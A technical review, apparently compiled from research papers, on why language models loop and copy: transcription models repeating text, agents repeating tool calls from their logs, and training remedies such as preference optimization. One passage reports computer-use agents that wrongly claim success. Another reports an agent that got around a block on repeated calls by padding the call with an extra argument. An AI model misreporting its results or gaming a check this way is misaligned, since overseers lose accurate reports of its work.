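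The difference from GSM-Infinite may come from what the model has to do with the text. The Shakespeare prompt labels the plays as old data and states the whole problem after them, so the model can ignore the plays. In GSM-Infinite, the model has to search for facts among similar descriptions, and writing out candidates is one way to do that. The plays are also much less regular than the numerical filler, so this comparison can't show whether the search or the regularity matters more.

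A wrong answer to a long prompt does not show that the model copied, because a long input can reduce accuracy even when there is nothing to copy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed filler between the facts of a problem and the question, then prevented the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question increased. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at adding three listed numbers fell from 97% to 47%.

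Du and colleagues also found that copying can help. They had Mistral-7B first recite the relevant facts and then answer from a new prompt that contained the recited text without the filler. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain depends on the model reciting the right facts. Because the new prompt left out the filler, the result doesn't show that reciting the facts would help as much if the filler stayed in place.

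The evidence that length causes copying therefore comes only from inputs where greater length also means a larger amount of similar text to search. A direct test would hide the same facts in two kinds of filler, uniform entries and varied prose, and measure ten-word overlap at several lengths. If overlap rose equally with both, the likely cause would be length or the longer search. If it rose only with the uniform entries, regular structure would be the better explanation.

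## How often do models loop when they transcribe documents?

Most models tested on transcribing documents loop at least occasionally. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (Van Strien, 2026) reports results from November 2026 for 26 models that transcribed 2,165 pages of old books. Nineteen of them got stuck in a loop on at least one page, and the worst did so on more than 6% of the pages.

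These models perform optical character recognition (OCR), writing out the text of a page from a picture of it. Each token depends on both the picture and the text written so far.

On a page of prose, the last few words transcribed usually occur only once, so the model can use them to find its place. In a table with "Norway" in forty consecutive rows, the transcribed text looks almost the same after twelve rows as after thirteen, and only the image shows how many rows remain. Each identical row also makes the model more likely to write another. If it loses its place in the image, the text gives little indication of when to stop.

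A correct transcription can look much like a loop because the original document may itself be repetitive. For this reason, penalties on repeated tokens aren't feasible for transcription, according to *Engineering Insights*, the software company LlamaIndex's account of failures in its own document service.

### Old books and a blank page

FineBooks, a collaboration between Hugging Face and EleutherAI, runs the leaderboard that van Strien used. According to FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, the pages come from six natural-history volumes in English, German, French and Latin, which experts had transcribed for an earlier European project.

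In 20 of the runs, 768 outputs, or about 1.8% of the total, reached the length limit. Van Strien found that nearly all such outputs on these pages were loops. The rates may not apply to other books. Pages from the same volume share a typeface and a layout, so a model that has trouble with either could loop on many of them.

In one of the loops, a model called OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times when transcribing a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal. It stopped when it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the same sentence on a blank page, but only once.

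So a model can loop even when the page contains no text. OvisOCR2 invented a sentence and then kept copying its own output. Inventing text and repeating it seem to be separate faults, since the other three models invented text without repeating it. One page can't show how often blank pages cause loops, but it does mean that when a model loops on an index page, we can't assume the index's structure caused the loop.

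### Three ways to detect a loop

The software that runs a model normally records whether an output ended by itself or reached the length limit. Many archives keep only the text, so van Strien tested three ways of finding loops without that record.

| Check | What it requires | Loops found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several outputs share the greatest length | a batch of outputs | 719 of 749 | 0 |
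| The output is as long as the limit | the limit for that run | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| The end of the output compresses well | only the text | 736 of 749 | 51 in about 40,000 |

The first check looks for two or more outputs that share the greatest token count. That count is probably the limit, because all outputs that reach a limit have the same length. When van Strien used the server's recorded counts, this check found all 768 outputs that reached the limit. The table uses counts made afterwards from the saved text, which are less accurate because text doesn't always split into the same tokens the second time. The check misses the limit if only one output reaches it, and gives a false positive if two ordinary pages tie for the greatest length.

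The second check compares each output with the known limit, allowing a margin of eight tokens. It found all 84 loops by a model called dots.ocr, including 9 that it missed without the margin. It still misses some extreme loops, such as one character repeated thousands of times, because these can split into a very different number of tokens. The limit can also be hard to find. Published instructions for the models gave the right limit for only 7 of 19 runs, and the configuration files never did.

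The third check flags an output of at least 3,000 characters if its last 500 characters shrink to less than 30% of their size when compressed. The repeated fox sentence shrank to about 12%. The check uses only the end of the output because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts to loop.

Van Strien chose the compression thresholds using the same data, so the results in the table overstate how well the check works. When he chose the thresholds without one model's outputs and then tested them on those outputs, the check found 99.6% of loops but raised 143 false flags. On a second collection of 7,650 outputs, it found 392 of 412 loops and raised 75 false flags, so about one flag in six was wrong.

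Many of the false flags came from regular pages. Indexes often use dot leaders, the rows of dots that connect an entry to its page number:

> Auk, great . . . . . . . . . . . . . . 14
> Bittern . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . 22

DeepSeek-OCR-2 correctly transcribed a page like this from the index of a 1907 bird book and stopped well before the limit. Dots and spaces made up 76% of the last 500 bytes, which compressed to 114 bytes, or 23% of their size, so the check wrongly flagged the transcription as a loop. Tables cause the same error when they contain padding or rows of empty cells. Of 12 false flags that van Strien read in the second collection, 11 were on tables.

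Counting loops, such as "779. S", "780. E", "781. S", cause the opposite error and escape the check.

These errors matter for any comparison between types of page. The compression check would exaggerate the loop rate for tables and indexes with dot leaders, and it would miss some loops in numbered lists. Checking whether the output reached the token limit avoids both errors, but it also flags dense pages. In a set of historical newspapers, the output for 190 pages reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half of those outputs were loops. Some tables of numbers were also cut off at a limit of 4,096 tokens.

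### Loops that follow a mistake

In *Nougat* (2023), Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues at Meta presented an early model that converts pictures of scientific papers into formatted text. With greedy decoding, the model looped on 1.5% of test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. On text in non-Latin scripts, it began repeating itself immediately.

Blecher and colleagues noticed that loops generally followed a mistake. On a page from an old textbook, for example, the model wrote a comma instead of a dot and then began to loop. They added some errors to the training text, because correct text alone contains no examples of how to continue after an error.

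In one experiment, each training page had a 10% chance of having a random token replaced with a wrong one. Each replacement was followed by another 10% draw, until a draw failed. By that description, about nine in ten pages stayed unchanged. Even so, the number of failed pages in unfamiliar documents fell by 32%, with no observed loss of accuracy. The paper doesn't give the failure rates before and after, so we can't tell how many loops remained.

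Some of Nougat's loops weren't exact repeats. The model could alternate between two sentences while changing a few words, and in reference lists it sometimes numbered its repetitions. So loops can occur in regular lists and continue the numbering, much as in template following. Blecher and colleagues don't say how often this happened, or whether it was more common in reference lists than elsewhere.

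To catch these variations, they examined the model's scores instead of its text. Let ℓ be the score of the top-ranked token at each step. They calculated two quantities:

VarWin(x) = variance of ℓ over a window of 15 tokens starting at x

VarEnd(x) = variance of VarWin from x to the end of the output

In a loop, the scores tend to settle into a steady pattern, so the second quantity becomes small. If it falls below 6.75 and stays there, the method reports a loop. To stop a loop early, the method uses only the last 200 tokens and half the threshold. A long table might also trigger it if the model's scores stay steady throughout, and Blecher and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

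### Keeping track of the place on the page

In *LOCR*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined where Nougat's attention fell on the page. When the layout was complex, Nougat failed to focus on the right place and began to repeat itself. They therefore built a model, also called LOCR, that predicts the position of the next token as well as the token itself.

LOCR divides the page into a grid and gives each square a score for how likely it is to contain the next token. An additional rule lowers the score of squares that it has already read:

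new score = old score + log(σ) × (number of tokens already read in that square)

With σ = 0.85, each token already read multiplies a square's chance, relative to an unread square, by 0.85, so ten tokens reduce it to about a fifth. Setting σ to 1 turns the rule off.

This rule discourages the model from rereading the same place on the page. It should still allow the model to write "Norway" in forty rows, because each one is in a different place. The rule only works for transcription, where every output token corresponds to a position in the input.

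Sun and colleagues compared LOCR with the larger version of Nougat on papers from the same source as the training data and on two unfamiliar collections. They detected loops with Blecher and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of pages with a loop.

| Papers | Nougat | LOCR, rule off | LOCR, σ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 4.4 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Quantum physics | 13.2 | 18.1 | 1.3 |
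| Marketing | 8.1 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

Without the rule against rereading, LOCR looped more than Nougat on all three collections, so predicting positions wasn't enough to reduce looping. Turning the rule on changed only how the model chose its next position, yet it removed most of the loops. This is good evidence that losing track of the position on the page contributes to loops, at least in a model of this design.

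Looping on even a modest share of pages can spoil the transcripts of many documents. Nougat looped on 13.2% of the quantum physics pages, and 55% of the papers had at least one page where it looped.

### Tables, lists and narrow training data

In *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) connect loops with how models learn document structure, and attribute them partly to unstable boundaries in tables, forms and lists. If a model mishandles the end of a row, it may write the row again, and the error can spread through the rest of the table.

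Ordinary training gives each token equal weight, although a token that ends a row affects the output more than most. Li and colleagues gave tokens inside tables and similar structures four times the weight:

loss = −Σₜ αₜ log P(correct tokenₜ), where αₜ is 4 inside these structures and 1 elsewhere

The researchers also identify two weaknesses in training data. Pages produced by automatically converting scientific papers have a limited range of layouts, so a model may learn those layouts too closely and loop on others. Complete pages with correct transcriptions are scarce. In response, the researchers generated about 3 million artificial pages by placing tables, formulas and paragraphs into layouts from a library of 576,000. They trained the model first on separate elements and then on whole pages.

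To test each change, they trained versions of their one-billion-parameter model without it. They counted an output as a loop if it repeated the same structured pattern more than ten times and reached the length limit. They tested the models on ordinary scanned and digital pages, and on photographs of the same pages crumpled, badly lit or displayed on a screen. These are the loop rates in percent.

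| Training | Original pages | Photographed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Converted papers instead of artificial pages | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| No extra weight on structures | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Elements and whole pages mixed from the start | 4.2 | 4.9 |

All three changes helped, and varied layouts helped most on the photographs. In a separate test, increasing the whole-page training data from 1 million to 3 million artificial pages cut the loop rate on the original pages from 7.9% to 3.8%. Adding a fourth million made almost no difference, probably because the same elements and layouts kept recurring.

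The evidence that unstable tables cause loops is indirect. Extra weight on structures more than halved the loop rate on the original pages, which fits that explanation. But Li and colleagues don't say how many of the loops were in tables, and the extra weight may have improved the model in other ways.

### Do indexes cause more loops than prose?

These studies all report loop rates for whole collections, without separate rates for indexes, tables and prose, so they can't show whether an index is more likely to cause a loop than a page of ordinary text. Only individual examples support the claim that indexes cause loops in transcription.

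Sun and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by type of page, because they counted loops on first pages separately. Nougat looped on 5.3% of first pages in the familiar collection, compared with 4.4% of all pages. The relative gap was similar for quantum physics (15.4% and 13.2%) and much wider for marketing (16.9% and 8.1%).

The first page of a paper usually has a title, names, addresses and an abstract in different positions and sizes. Its layout is more complicated than that of later pages, but it doesn't consist of many similar entries. These figures therefore suggest that a confusing layout can cause loops without much repeated structure. Indexes could also have a high rate, but Sun and colleagues didn't count them separately.

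The photographed pages provide a cleaner comparison because they had the same text and tables as the originals but were harder to read. With Li and colleagues' full method, photographing the pages raised the loop rate from 2.1% to 4.3%. Repeated structure can't explain that increase, but it could still make the effect worse, for example if a model is more likely to lose its place in a blurred table than in blurred prose.

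A higher loop rate for indexes could also have causes other than dot leaders. Indexes often have small type, several columns and more text per page than prose, and any of these could make a model lose its place. Comparing the same entries with and without dot leaders, at the same type size and in the same number of columns, would isolate the effect of the dots.

### Training models to reject loops

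A model can also learn from examples of its own failures. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, mostly printed text, with some legal documents and handwriting. They counted an output as a loop if it repeated passages and reached the length limit.

Before further training, openly available models looped at rates ranging from 0.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 34% for Gemma-3-4B. Dots.ocr looped on 6.9% of these pages, compared with 3.9% of the natural-history pages. The same model can therefore loop at quite different rates on different documents, although the two studies also used different limits and definitions.

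Cardoso and colleagues first trained five models on correct transcriptions. This reduced loops in four of them but raised the rate from 0.6% to 3.2% in the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Training increases this margin:

margin = log(P(better) ÷ P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse))

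Here P is the probability the model gives an answer, and P₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The margin grows when the better answer becomes more likely or the worse one less likely. A looping output is a natural choice for the worse answer, and the researchers deliberately kept such outputs among their 49,170 pairs.

The loop rate fell in all five models. These are the results as numbers of pages, calculated from the percentages:

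| Model | Correct transcriptions only | With DPO added |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 |

The paper gives two different rates for olmOCR-2-7B. Most of the counts are so small that a few pages could change the size of the improvement. The reduction in Gemma is much more reliable, and the results point in the same direction across models, which also supports the method. But many of the pairs didn't contain a loop, so general improvements in transcription may account for some of the effect.

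The models write headers, footers, margins and main text into separate fields, but even after DPO they tended to copy parts of the headers and footers into the main text. Cardoso and colleagues added a program that looks for exact matches at the beginning and end of the main text, which fixed more than 80% of these cases.

Loops spoil their own pages and also slow down others, because one computer usually processes many pages at once. In tests with three collections, Cardoso and colleagues estimated that replacing each looping request with one of average length would have cut the total time by 4%, 10% and 42%. Requests that did not loop took 15% to 71% longer on average while a loop was running.

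LlamaIndex describes similar delays in its own service, where loops of spaces, line breaks or standard phrases tied up connections and contributed to outages. The company now stops an output when it detects repetition, then retries at a different temperature or with another model. It gives no success rates for these measures.

A loop in one model's output can also cause another model to loop. LlamaIndex's service runs several models in sequence, and if one passes 500 blank lines to the next, the second model sometimes continues the pattern. The company therefore removes excess spaces and line breaks between steps.

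## Why do agents repeat actions already in their own history?

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that writes files. The program around the model, called the harness, runs each call and adds the call and its result to the context. The model then writes its next call. The context becomes a log of similar entries, as in this invented example:

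> search(name="great auk") → 2 results
> open(result=1) → error: result must be text
> open(result=1) → error: result must be text

An agent's log has a fixed format and changing content. The agent writes part of each entry, so each time it repeats a call, it gives itself another copy to continue from.

An agent may repeat a call because it copies the call from its log, or because the log no longer contains the call, so nothing in the context shows that the work is done. Removing old calls should reduce copying but make the agent more likely to redo finished work. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which effect is larger.

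### Recording a failed call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how a failed tool call affects the probability that a model will make the same call again. The test used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as looking up a contact or adding a calendar event. Gumaan introduced typical mistakes into correct calls, such as changing "find_contact" to "find_contacts", and compared how probable each faulty call was before the attempt and after the call and its error message were in the log.

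One measure compares the probabilities of four candidates: the faulty call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the faulty call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding would never have produced the faulty call before the attempt, but would have produced it in 19% of cases afterwards. That rate ranged from 0% in two models to 43% in the smallest, so even a large rise in share doesn't always make the faulty call the model's top choice.

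A log entry puts the text of the call into the context and also reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If *a* is the failed call and *C* is the context before it, the rise in log-probability has two parts:

copying term = log P(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral reply)

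Adding the terms cancels out the neutral reply and leaves the total effect of recording the failure. In natural logarithms, this total averaged 17.4 across the six models, and the copying term made up 14.5 of it (83%). Each token of the call became about 2.8 times as probable.

The meaning term was positive in all six models, so the error messages did not help them avoid the mistake. This may be because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. In a second experiment, with Python programs that failed their tests, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error output made the models a little less likely to repeat the faulty program. But the copying term was far larger.

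Gumaan varied the log entry for two of the models. Shortening the error message made no measurable difference, and neither did adding detail, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. Recording a different failed call that shared most of its tokens with the first had a much weaker effect, so the exact text matters. The log-probability of the same call was 3.3 higher after two failures than after one, and 4.0 higher after three. Self-reinforcement therefore continued even though an error message followed every copy.

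### When the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan also ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with greedy decoding and a limit of six steps per task. The conditions differed only in how they treated failed calls. The second column gives the share of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failed call in the same run. The last two columns are counts calculated from percentages.

| Treatment of a failed call | Repeated failures | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
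|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 7 | 10 |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 4 | 14 |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 2 | 8 |
| Keep both but block the same call | 8% | 3 | 10 |
| Use the description and the block | 7% | 1 | 8 |
| Delete the attempt | 80% | 16 | 8 |

Deleting the attempt was by far the worst treatment, because it restores the exact context that led to the failure, and greedy decoding then produces the same call again. The 80% figure is close to the maximum, since even six identical failures in a row contain only five repeats, or 83%. Gumaan notes that sampling at a higher temperature would add some variation, so the effect should be weaker in agents that don't decode greedily.

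The description names the tool and the type of error but leaves out the call. In the probability test, it removed 76% of the rise in probability. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the two models tested, so the benefit comes from leaving out the call. In the free runs, the description roughly halved the share of repeated failures, but with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

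Blocking the call during decoding reduced repetition more clearly, but the agent did not solve more tasks. On one task, it got around the block by adding pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, which did not correct the mistake.

Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of those calls. It repeated fewer failed calls in the free runs, but that drop could have been due to chance. Yet the agent solved four more tasks with the instruction, and Gumaan doesn't try to explain why. Another serious problem was that 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call.

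### Summarising the history

When an agent's log becomes too long, the harness often replaces the older part with a summary. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects repetition on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems converted into tasks with tools. The paper counts a whole run as looping if the agent even once repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. This is a much weaker condition than a repetition loop that continues until something stops it.

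In one run, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The loop rate rose to 57.3% in the main comparison, where the harness summarised the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens and kept only the instructions, the task and the six latest messages in full. With a threshold of 2,048 tokens, the rate was 64.7%. Looping runs with the 4,096-token threshold contained 6.5 repeated calls on average.

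The effect also occurs in larger models. On tasks long enough to trigger summarising, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and 61.9% with summaries. Two smaller Gemini models also looped more with summaries. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries.

Shortening the log therefore usually increased repetition, which is evidence against a long log being the main cause. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose the next action eight times for each of 300 histories that the harness had already summarised. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the call and its result were in the context, and in 48.8% when the researchers removed them.

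The extra loops in whole runs also came from missing records. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the context, close to the 29.0% loop rate with full history. In another 32.1% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had summarised.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) found that small models without history often repeated the same clicks. Adding one earlier screenshot raised the average success rate from about 18% to over 25%. Four screenshots raised it to 28.6%, but eight gave only 27.2%. Lee and Choi analysed failures by type in one model. With a longer history, fewer of its runs were stuck until the step limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting success.

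Agents can still loop when their summary explicitly lists past actions. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% of runs with a trace of every call and 62.7% with a ledger of actions it had tried. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 64.4% of runs with a structured trace, compared with 47.1% with an ordinary summary. The regular format of these lists may encourage repetition, but the evidence is inconsistent, since Qwen3-8B looped slightly less with the trace than with an ordinary summary. The lists also differ from ordinary summaries in content as well as format.

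### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gumaan's probability test suggests that recording a call makes a model more likely to repeat it, while Chen and colleagues found that removing the record makes repetition more likely. But both studies found that agents repeat themselves more when a harness deletes a call they chose themselves. In Gumaan's free runs, deletion raised repeated failures from 31% to 80%.

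The conflicting result comes from the probability test, in which Gumaan wrote the failed calls. Those calls were improbable at first, so their probability could rise a lot once their text was in the log. An agent's own call is usually already probable before it enters the log, and deleting it restores the context in which the model produced it.

Chen and colleagues' data show how strong the initial preference can be. They rebuilt the context in six ways at 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped. The table shows how often the model's next action was the call it had been repeating.

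| Context given to the model | Same call chosen |
|---|---|
| History before it first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, with a note that it had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with the call's result added to the note | 29.0% |
| History just after it first made the call | 4.9% |
| Full history at the point where it looped | 16.5% |
| Full history with the record of the call removed | 53.3% |

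The note about the proposed call put the call's text into the context but did not make the model more likely to choose it. Adding the result sharply reduced repetition, presumably because the model already had the information the call would return. In a related test, giving the model only the returned value, without stating that it had made the call, reduced repetition nearly as much as keeping the original record.

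A failed call leaves its step unfinished, so the right next action is often a slightly corrected version of the same call. Since the new call should closely resemble the one in the log, the model can copy the mistake too. A completed call usually leaves nothing to correct. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement, although a repeated error can also count as a loop in CodeGym if the error message is identical each time.

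Another test supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues examined 80 points where the same call had previously returned a different result, so trying it again was reasonable. At these points, the record of the earlier call reduced repetition only from 64.8% to 51.7%, while at the looping points it reduced repetition from 53.3% to 16.5%. The model was therefore responding both to the presence of the call and to whether another attempt might be useful.

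Model size may matter too. Qwen3-8B is nearly five times as large as the largest model that Gumaan tested, and in the SmolLM2 family, recording a failed call raised its log-probability less in larger models. The increase was 23.9 in the 135-million-parameter model, 18.6 in the 360-million-parameter model and 13.9 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But the other three models came from different families, so the evidence for a trend with size comes from only one family.

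A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using the line as a forecast. Even taken at face value, it predicts a rise at 8 billion parameters, so size alone wouldn't explain the difference. Running Gumaan's probability test on Qwen3-8B would help settle this, and the test needs only a few hundred short calculations per model.

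The studies also measure repetition over different lengths of time. A record of past calls can make an immediate repeat unlikely without preventing repeats over a whole run. If a run has 12 steps and each step after the first has a 3.3% chance of repeating an earlier call, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − 0.967¹¹, or 31%. That is close to the 29.0% loop rate with full history, where runs averaged about 12 steps. The match is only suggestive, because the 3.3% counts only repeats of the latest call and comes from summarised histories.

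With full history, repeats also rose from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Later steps have more earlier calls to repeat, and harder tasks are more likely to last that long, so the increase doesn't show that a longer log causes copying.

### Training an agent on its own repeats

Because the agent often repeats calls that are still in its context, Chen and colleagues tried changing the model as well as the log. They trained it with direct preference optimization, the method that Cardoso and colleagues applied to transcription loops. Each training pair had a repeated call as the worse answer and the agent's next action in the same run that was not a repeat as the better one. In the server example, the better answer was the call that marked the server as visited.

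After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs with summaries, down from 57.3%. The average run shortened from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Two larger models also looped much less after training on their own pairs, and their success rates rose by about seven percentage points.

Some of the improvement could come from shorter runs, which have fewer chances to loop. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model ended the task in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.6% before training. But repeats also fell at the same stage of a run, from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps 6 to 10, so shorter runs can't explain the whole effect.

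Training the model to compare a repeated action with a suitable alternative worked much better than using either part alone. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the better actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When they replaced the better action in each pair with a random action from the same history, it looped in 41.9%.

When the record of the earlier call was removed from the context, the trained model repeated the call in 15.0% of samples, compared with 43.3% for the original model. Better use of the log therefore can't be the only reason training reduced repeats. The model may also have learned to avoid the kinds of call that often turn out to be repeats.

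Blocking repeated calls changed the model's choices less than training did. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that blocked any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block, compared with 13.6% for the trained model. The block also didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

### Reports from people who build agents

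Copying from the log may get worse when the log is very long. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though Google calls this observation anecdotal.

According to a passage of the report reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the game harness stored the agent's actions and summarised them every 100 turns, and the context also contained the earlier summaries and a map. Another copy of Gemini criticised the agent's play every 25 turns. Because the context contained this other material, we can't attribute the repetition to the uniform action entries. A game of this kind also requires many repeated moves.

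Google's observation is compatible with the CodeGym results because the two cover different context lengths. Full-history runs of Qwen3-8B on CodeGym averaged about 24,000 tokens. A record of past actions could help prevent repeats at that length but become less useful, or even harmful, when the history is several times as long. Testing this would require running the same agent from the same point in a game with more or less of its history.

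*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), a post on lessons from building the commercial agent Manus, attributes some repetition to the format of the log. *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of the post, explains that a context full of similar actions and results can lead an agent to continue the pattern when it is no longer the best choice. It gives the example of an agent reviewing 20 résumés one after another. Such an agent could follow its earlier reviews as a template and treat the twentieth résumé like the first nineteen, without repeating any call exactly.

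Practitioners recommend making the log less uniform. *Engineering Context for AI Agents*, a machine-written summary of the same advice, mentions varying the phrasing and the data's layout, and adding small amounts of noise. The advice is based on practitioners' experience rather than a controlled test. It fits Yan and colleagues' finding that varying the labels in a prompt weakened a model's tendency to follow the format, but their experiment didn't involve agents. But variation might also make a past action harder for the model to recognise.

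Manus's developers also advise leaving failed actions and their error messages in the log, so that the model can adjust. Both they and Gumaan oppose deleting all trace of a failure, but they differ on whether the exact call should stay. Manus may use much larger models than those Gumaan tested, and larger models may benefit more from seeing the original mistake. Even for small models, replacing the call with a description can remove information the agent needs, for example when the error is in one value and the agent has to see what it wrote.

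## Where does the tendency come from in training, and can training remove it?

Copying helps a model predict much of its training text. Each training step adjusts the model to make the token that actually comes next in a document more probable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of web pages for training, about 60% of tokens have already appeared in the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens.

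Part of that figure comes from words such as "the", which a model can predict without copying. A stricter measure counts only repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, another large collection, complete a pair that occurred earlier in the same training passage. This count still includes common pairs such as "of the", but also names and technical terms, which a model can predict much better by looking back at the earlier occurrence.

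### Phrases that share a template

Training text also rewards following templates. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in one passage that follow the same pattern. In one example, a medical text contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year, though the years differ. An index consists almost entirely of parallel structures.

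To detect them, the researchers used the idea that practice on one phrase should help with another phrase of the same pattern. They took GPT-2 small, which was already trained, and recorded the probability it gave to the last token of the later phrase, here "2013". They then trained it for a single step on the earlier phrase and measured the probability again:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

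If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 0.020 to 0.030, the strength is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Testing every pair separately would take too long, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. This shortcut identifies a passage that contains a matching phrase, but not which phrase matches. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact scores.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token. They continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained the same models on text with an equal number of random replacements elsewhere. They tested how well the models learned nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a string, from 64 to 128 examples in a prompt.

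Accuracy above chance fell by 51.1% on average when the replacements broke parallel structures, and by 1.5% when they fell on random tokens. The models in the first group had lost much of their ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but not the skills themselves. After direct training on 128 examples of each task, both groups did about equally well.

Exact repeats explain only part of this loss. When the researchers left phrases that ended in the same two tokens intact, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Accuracy at copying a string fell by 81.8%, even though exact repetitions remained in the training text. Copying and template following therefore seem to develop partly from the same text, so it would be hard to remove one by filtering the data without weakening the other.

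The experiment is better evidence that models need these patterns than that the patterns created their ability to learn from examples. The models already had that ability, and the random tokens taught them that familiar patterns end unpredictably. Text that lacked templates might do less damage. The loss also shrank with model size, from about 71% in the smallest model to 38% in the largest. The researchers didn't measure loops.

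### Repetitive text in, repetitive text out

More direct evidence about loops comes from varying the amount of exact repetition in the training text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* did this with five collections, including Wikipedia articles, court documents and scientific papers. The researchers sorted the texts in each collection by the share of two-word sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same text. They then split each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part.

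Models trained on more repetitive parts of the training data wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. But grouping texts by how repetitive they were probably also grouped them by subject and layout. For example, articles with long lists may have ended up together. The correlation therefore doesn't show that repetition itself was the cause.

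The same researchers further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three sets of instructions and answers, one of which they had built from Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of two-word sequences that were duplicates.

| Further training | In the training text | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of general instructions | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and the Wikipedia set | 9.7% | 41.6% |
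| Wikipedia set only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Training on the least repetitive text produced the least repetitive output. But the last two rows differ by less than one percentage point in training-text repetition and by more than 12 in output repetition, so something else must matter too. Training on Alpaca may teach a model to finish its answer, which leaves less text in which a loop could start.

A training method called repetition dropout randomly hides some repeated word sequences from the model's attention heads, so the model has to predict what comes next without them. Researchers report that this substantially reduced repetition in the output. Because the training text stayed the same and only the model's access to repeated words changed, the result suggests that learning from repetition helps cause repetitive output. The method also gives the model less practice at copying when copying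 is right.

In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then more slowly beyond that. The 66-billion-parameter model still wrote highly repetitive text with greedy decoding.

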